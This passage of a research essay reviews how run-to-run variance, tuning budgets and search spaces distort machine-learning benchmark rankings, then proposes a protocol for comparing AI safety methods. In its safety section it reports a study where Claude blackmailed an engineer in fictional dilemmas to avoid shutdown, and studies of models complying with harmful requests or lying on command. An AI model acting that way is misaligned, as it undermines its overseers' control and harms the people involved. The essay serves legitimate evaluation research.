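Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the budget. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. For each source, such as the starting weights or how the data were split into training and test sets, they retrained the model 200 times, varying only that source. To measure the effect of tuning, they ran each of several search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per run.

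The way the data were split caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search caused about as much as the starting weights did. Some of the variation from the split cancels when two methods use the same one, so these figures overstate the split's effect on a direct comparison. Run-to-run variation is still large compared with the effects of some well-known errors. Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing settings on the test set raised the average score by less than one standard deviation between runs in 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

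Omi and colleagues found that settings usually matter more than seeds, but they compared all the settings in a search, including bad ones. Bouthillier and colleagues compared only the winners of repeated searches, so their result for tuning need not contradict that finding. Short searches would probably produce more varied winners.

Most researchers tune once and then repeat the training with new seeds. These runs share the same settings, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of one score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average over k runs is

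V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.2, an average over 100 runs is only about as precise as an average over five independent ones. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, averaging runs that differed only in their starting weights was never more precise than averaging about two independent repeats of the whole procedure, however many runs they used. Changing everything except the tuned settings gave the precision of between 2 and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. Doing 100 of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for settings each time.

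They also simulated how often different rules for choosing a winner make mistakes. Comparing one run of each method found a false improvement about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of the improvements large enough to matter. Their own rule uses the share of paired runs in which method A beats method B. A counts as better if the confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 50 percent and extends past 75 percent. This rule found a false improvement about 5 percent of the time and missed about 30 percent of the improvements large enough to matter.

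If both methods' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a method that wins 75 percent of the time has a mean score about 0.95 standard deviations better than the other's. The 75 percent threshold is a judgment about which gains matter, and someone who would benefit from a smaller gain could reasonably set it lower.

### Searches that support opposite conclusions

Repeated runs can't reveal that a search space left out one method's good settings. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this by rerunning the CIFAR-10 comparison of Adam and SGD. Like Choi and colleagues, they found that SGD's lead disappeared once they also tuned Adam's ε. The confidence intervals missed the problem because they accounted for variation between runs but not for the choice of search space. Cooper and colleagues doubt that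 statistics alone can account for that choice, since researchers don't draw search spaces from a known distribution.

They instead imagine a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can run searches with any ranges and seeds, delete some of the results and hand over the rest, but it has a limited computing time, t. The demon represents bad luck and careless habits as well as cheating. A method of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if the demon can't steer the researcher to either of two opposite conclusions:

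not (◇ₜ B p and ◇ₜ B not-p)

Here p is a claim such as "SGD beats Adam", B p means the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means the demon can reliably bring this about within time t.

In principle, the defense is simple. The researcher accepts p only if the results support it and the demon could not have produced results supporting the opposite. The demon can't then get both conclusions accepted, because accepting p requires that evidence for not-p be out of its reach. In practice, nobody can check every search the demon might run, so Cooper and colleagues propose a version for random search:

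1. Run K × R trials and divide them into R groups of K.
2. Draw a conclusion from each group separately.
3. Accept the conclusion only if all R groups agree.

Their proof requires a limit on how much the permitted search distributions can differ. No setting may be more than e^γ times as likely under one distribution as under another. The number of groups must then be at least

R = √(t e^(γK) / K)

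Suppose the demon can run 1,000 trials and each group has 10. If a setting can be at most 10 percent more likely under one distribution than another, 17 groups, or 170 trials, are enough. If it can be twice as likely, the researcher needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon's budget. The defense is therefore practical only when researchers already nearly agree on the search space.

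The proof doesn't cover the original dispute about Adam. One search fixed ε at its default and the other varied it, so the ratio between their probabilities has no upper bound. For the proof to apply, researchers would first have to agree that ε should vary.

Cooper and colleagues also tested a looser version of the defense that accepts less than full agreement. They raised the range for ε until Adam started to do worse, then ran 200 trials for each optimizer. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 11 sets of results and recorded the majority conclusion. In 78.8 percent of rounds, that conclusion was that SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher who required 75 percent agreement would accept it, but would conclude nothing if the requirement were 80 percent. Even the strict version guarantees only that the demon can't get opposite conclusions accepted, not that an accepted conclusion is true.

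### How often rankings fail

The reruns show that unequal tuning or compute budgets can change a ranking, but not how often this happens, because these comparisons aren't a random sample. Researchers may be more likely to recheck results that already look doubtful, and striking reversals may be easier to publish than confirmations.

Publication bias affects original papers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found evidence of it in research on solving fluid equations. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the 82 articles McGreivy and Hakim reviewed claimed to beat traditional methods, and that 79 percent of those claims relied on weak baselines. It also cites a psychology comparison in which 96 percent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of papers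 that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. These figures make a bias among reruns plausible, where the striking result would be a failed claim, but they don't measure it.

People who rerun comparisons also make choices that can affect the result. Choi and colleagues replaced some of their search spaces after poor initial choices and disclosed the earlier ones. The choice of tasks matters too. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random sets of 10 to 20 datasets and searched them for sets that favored particular algorithms. For each of three algorithms, they found a set of 10 or 12 datasets on which it ranked clearly first.

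Reproduction rates don't show how often rankings fail either. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites Raff's reproduction of 162 out of 255 papers without using the authors' code. Cooper and colleagues point out that a result can be reproducible and still come from an unfair comparison.

A better estimate would require choosing the comparisons before knowing their results. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, did this for 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They had a language model build a baseline for each task, with a 30-minute limit and no pretrained weights. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning method.

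This is good evidence that many published methods lacked a strong baseline, but the one-in-three figure isn't a general failure rate. Ellington and colleagues included only papers with public data, and for most tasks the language model could read the score it had to beat. They also built new baselines instead of retuning the ones in the papers. They did not retune the published methods either, and some of those might have regained their lead with the same help.

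## Comparison standards for benchmarks of safety methods

Rerunning published comparisons one at a time is slow, and the people who do it make debatable choices of their own. The designers of a shared benchmark can settle many of those choices before anyone knows which method will win. AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, goes further than most benchmarks by making the tuning procedure part of each entry. A benchmark of safety methods could use many of the same rules, but would need others for problems that don't arise in AlgoPerf.

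### How AlgoPerf treats tuning

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), Dahl, Schneider and colleagues tuned AdamW with two search spaces, one entirely inside the other. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better median results on all eight tasks. On one image classifier, the error was 22.0 percent with the narrow space and 23.6 percent with the broad one. A researcher could therefore accidentally weaken an AdamW baseline by choosing ranges too wide for the number of trials. Like Teja S and colleagues, Dahl and colleagues concluded that the tuning protocol has to count as part of the algorithm, and they designed AlgoPerf around that idea.

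Everyone who enters trains the same models on the same data and hardware. Entrants control the update rule, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data, but they can't change the model. An entry's result on each task is the time it takes to reach a fixed target, such as an error rate of 22.6 percent on ImageNet. There are two rulesets:

- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies one search space for all the tasks, or a fixed list of settings. The organizers run a limited number of trials on each task and keep the time of the fastest one, as if the trials had run in parallel on separate machines. They repeat this search five times with new seeds and take the median.
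- **Self-tuning.** The entrant supplies a single setting for all the tasks, or software that adjusts its own settings during training. Any time spent on tuning counts toward the result.

The 2023 design allowed 20 trials per search under external tuning. For the first contest, the organizers cut this to five to save compute and make it harder for entries to overfit to the tasks.

For every factor τ from 1 to 4, the organizers calculate the share of tasks on which an entry took at most τ times as long as the fastest entry. The overall score is the average of this share over that range. Suppose an entry is fastest on half the tasks and takes twice as long as the fastest entry on the rest. Its share is 50 percent for τ below 2 and 100 percent from 2 to 4, so it scores (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2)/3, or 0.83. If it missed the target on the second half of the tasks, it would score 0.5.

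*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the results of the first contest. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won under external tuning and trained about 28 percent faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule, won under self-tuning and was about 8 percent faster than a separate baseline. MLCommons, the industry consortium that organized the contest, announced the same margins.

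Shampoo's lead over the baseline is more secure than its lead over the runner-up, an externally tuned version of Schedule-Free AdamW, which was only about 2 percent slower. When Kasimbeg and colleagues left out a task on predicting the properties of molecules, the runner-up moved into first place. The rankings also depend on how results are averaged. CASPR, another optimizer, ranked third by average speedup but eighth by the official score, because it had a valid time on only four of the eight tasks. The speedup calculation treated each missed target as if the entry had reached it just after time ran out.

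*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reported a second round of results, under self-tuning only. It compared 13 entries on nine tasks, and an updated Schedule-Free AdamW won. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which differs from AdamW by adding a slow average. Its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted no more than about 113,000 steps, so the entry was really a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth.

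### What safety adds

AlgoPerf gives each task a single target, but a safety method has to change one kind of behavior while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Which method wins can depend on how much weight a benchmark gives each goal. For instance, some unlearning rankings reversed when the score no longer included privacy.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, also found that their method's lead depended on the comparison standard. The method edits selected weights so that a language model lies less often when a prompt tells it to. They compared it with activation steering, a system prompt that asks for honesty, and other ways of choosing the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit led the best alternative by 0.4 points under their usual checks. The lead was 14.6 points when every method had to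 stay within 5 points of the original model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 9.2 points when every method had to stay within 2. On Falcon3-3B, the stricter limit cut the lead from 7.6 to 2.3 points.

Developers also can't tune a safety method on the situations that matter most, because they don't know in advance what users and attackers will try. They have to use a substitute, and a method can do well on the substitute but not in those situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Anthropic's model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown.

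Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with answers in which the model behaved well, lowered the rate to 15 percent. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations.

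Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement on the original test with about 1/28 as much data, and the model did better on the audits. The comparison doesn't prove that the difference in subject caused these results, because the advice data was also edited more carefully. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

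Rankings can also reverse on new tasks. For each model, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose one rival to the weight edit in advance, then tested both methods on new tasks without retuning. The weight edit led by an average of 7.2 points when the order to lie was inside a retrieved document, but trailed by 14.3 points in conversations where the model had already given a false answer. A developer who relied on the single-turn results could pick the wrong method for a chatbot that holds long conversations.

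Adopting a weak method could also do more harm in safety than in other fields. An overrated optimizer wastes compute, and its users can see the loss on their own data, whereas an overrated safety method can leave dangerous behavior in place while making the test useless as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases like the test risky for this reason. None of these studies measured harm in real use, so this argument for stricter standards is an inference.

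### How much safety scores vary

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on harmless instructions and then gave them 440 harmful requests. They trained each version five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73 percent of the requests after training with one seed and 82 percent with another.

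Some of this gap comes from randomness in the answers. That randomness alone would give a standard deviation of at most √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or about 2 points, and a typical range of less than 5 points over five runs. The training seed therefore probably matters too, although 9 points is the largest of the 20 ranges that Fraser and colleagues measured at this sampling temperature.

A 9-point range over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If two safety methods varied that much and each had five runs, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores would be about 2.5 points, so a 5-point lead would be borderline evidence that one was better.

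A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

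Inconsistent labeling caused some of these changes. Two labeling models agreed on only 89 percent of the answers that both judged. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, so a benchmark's overall score is steadier than the verdict on any one prompt. The variation matters more when the question is whether a model will ever comply with a particular dangerous request. If it complies 5 percent of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one compliant answer, compared with 5 percent for a single attempt.

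One safety method's lead over another can be just as unstable. In an early round of experiments, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues sampled answers with three seeds. On Phi-4-mini, the weight edit led the honesty prompt by 6.9, 0.8 and 3.4 points across the three seeds. On OLMo-2-1B, the edit trailed by 3.1 points with the first seed, which was within the noise. Pooling all three seeds put it 7.0 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 10.9. The seeds affected only the sampled answers, because the method involves no training. Training the model would add another source of variation.

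### A protocol for comparing safety methods

The eight rules below are a proposal based on these results and the earlier cases. "Evidence" means experiments show that breaking the rule changes scores or rankings. "Inference" means the rule rests mainly on an argument. The claim that all eight together would produce trustworthy rankings of safety methods is also an inference.

1. **Declare each method's search space before the trials start (evidence).** AdamW's results depended on the width of its search space, and Adam's deficit against SGD on one task disappeared once ε could vary. The developers of each method should propose its search space, since they know the method best. If the best settings fall at the edge of a range, the organizers should widen it and record the change.

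2. **Give the baselines the same tuning budget (evidence).** Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues started with 30 settings for their weight edit, 15 for steering and 3 for the honesty prompt. The 30 included five sets of prompts for building the edit. When they used the best single set for every model instead of choosing one per model, the edit's average lead fell from 4.3 to 1.8 points on one benchmark and from 2.9 to −0.3 on another. Organizers can give even a system prompt 20 trials by testing 20 wordings. Since equal trials are only one definition of a fair budget, they should record the compute as well.

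3. **Plot the expected best score against the number of trials (evidence).** In their 2026 study, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings for each of four optimizers. With up to five trials, the best choice was DiLoCo, which rarely failed badly. NAdamW and Muon overtook it with larger budgets. A similar curve for safety methods would let a developer with 5 trials and a developer with 50 use the same results to make different choices.

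4. **Choose settings on one set of data and report scores on another (evidence).** Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that new examples of the same kind are not enough. The final tests should include situations that differ in kind from anything used for tuning. AlgoPerf is a poor model here, because its first contest dropped the separate test targets in the 2023 design to keep the evaluation simple.

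5. **Fix the trade-off between safety and utility in advance (inference).** A benchmark could require every method to stay within 2 points of the original model's MMLU score, for example, and rank those that pass by safety. The choice of threshold clearly matters. In AlgoPerf's 2026 round, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first when the targets became 12 percent easier. But such results can't show which threshold is right. The argument for fixing it early is that organizers then can't pick the one that favors a particular method. Results at a second threshold would show how far the ranking depends on the choice.

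6. **Use fresh seeds for the final runs (evidence).** Fraser and colleagues' 9-point range is larger than many published leads. The organizers should retrain each method at its chosen setting with seeds that played no part in tuning. They should also sample several answers per prompt unless the temperature is zero. Larsen recommends three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

7. **State how much effort went into the evaluation (evidence).** Stronger attacks lowered the measured robustness of nearly every image classifier that Croce and Hein retested. A safety benchmark should report the attacks, the number of attempts per prompt and the grader. Every method should face the same standard attacks, plus an equal budget for attacks designed against that method in particular.

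8. **Publish every trial, including the failures (inference).** Readers could then draw their own budget curves and apply their own trade-off between safety and utility. They could also check what a method's settings actually did, which is how the supposed AdEMAMix entry turned out to be AdamW. Publication can't reveal work done before the official trials began, and there is no direct evidence that it makes rankings more accurate.

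Counting trials is harder when an AI agent does the tuning. An agent can read the log of one run before choosing the next, stop a run early or rewrite part of the method. Because each run can depend on earlier ones, the usual formula for the expected best score fails, as it does for Bayesian optimization. A reasonable rule would be to count every run the agent starts, add the compute used by the agent itself, and give the baselines the same agent with the same limits. A time limit like the one Ellington and colleagues set is easier to enforce, but it doesn't show how many ideas the agent tried. This advice is also an inference.

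### What the protocol would cost

Suppose a benchmark compares six methods on one model and one task. Each method gets 20 tuning trials and 5 final runs:

6 × 20 + 6 × 5 = 150 runs

The organizers of AlgoPerf's first contest planned 350 runs for each entry under external tuning, spread across eight tasks and six variants of those tasks.

A comparison of 150 runs is practical for small models. At the speeds Yang and colleagues measured for unlearning on a billion-parameter model, it would take 33 hours, including automatic scoring. Each additional model or task would add another 150 runs, and human graders or paid grading models would cost extra.

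A budget of 150 runs allows only one search per method, and that search may miss the good settings by chance. The miss wouldn't show up in the five final runs, because they all use the same poor setting. Running five searches per method, with one final run after each, would avoid this problem but take 630 runs. Repeating the search four more times for only the two leading methods would take fewer runs, adding 168 to the original 150, including the final ones.

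Five final runs are also too few to separate methods that are nearly tied. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 7 points by the usual power calculation. The benchmark should report smaller differences as unresolved or use more seeds.

### Objections to the protocol

One objection is that strict rules favor rich laboratories. Scoring the first AlgoPerf contest took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, and teams with members from Meta won under both rulesets. However, the organizers did the scoring runs, so entrants didn't pay for them. A team from research institutes in Tübingen came fourth under external tuning, ahead of the baseline. Kasimbeg and colleagues also proposed cutting repeated searches from five to three, which would save 40 percent of the compute.

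The objection is stronger for work done before the contest. A rich laboratory can run thousands of experiments to find a good search space and then enter a method that seems to need only five trials. Dahl and colleagues call this "off the books" tuning and say it is nearly impossible to measure. They argue that it does little harm if the method also works on new tasks, so a benchmark needs tasks varied enough to check this. Without a shared benchmark, rich laboratories would still have this advantage, and they would also choose and tune the baselines themselves.

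Another objection is that rankings of small models may not hold for larger ones. The evidence supports this concern. As models grew, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' weight edit gained more over the unedited model, but its lead over the best alternative generally did not increase. In their analysis of model size, the honesty prompt beat the edit by 9 to 17 points on OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. (Their main results put the edit 3.4 points ahead on the 7-billion-parameter model. Several related tables list a 1-billion-parameter model instead, so the main figure may be mislabeled.)

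The protocol can show where a ranking starts to change with model size, though it can't remove this uncertainty. Organizers could run all 150 trials and the final runs on a small model, then retune the two or three leading methods and the simplest baseline on a larger one. The baseline should be included even if it did badly on the small model, since a plain prompt may work better on models that are better at following instructions. If the order changes between the two sizes, nobody should assume the ranking holds for larger models.

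Entrants can also overfit to a public benchmark. AlgoPerf's organizers tried to discourage this with variants of the tasks, such as a network with a different activation function. Entrants knew the possible variants, but the organizers randomly chose which ones to use only after the entries were final. The variants had little effect on the ranking, apart from swapping two entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping them because of the cost, but acknowledged that the variants may have deterred overfitting.

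Safety benchmarks should keep some tests private, and these should differ in kind from the public ones and change with each round. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's test score could improve greatly while its behavior in other situations did not, which a benchmark without private tests would have missed. Organizers also need to consider when each model was trained. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the dilemmas used in the test, so the models could not have learned about it from the publication. Newer models may have been trained on text about any test that has been public for long enough.
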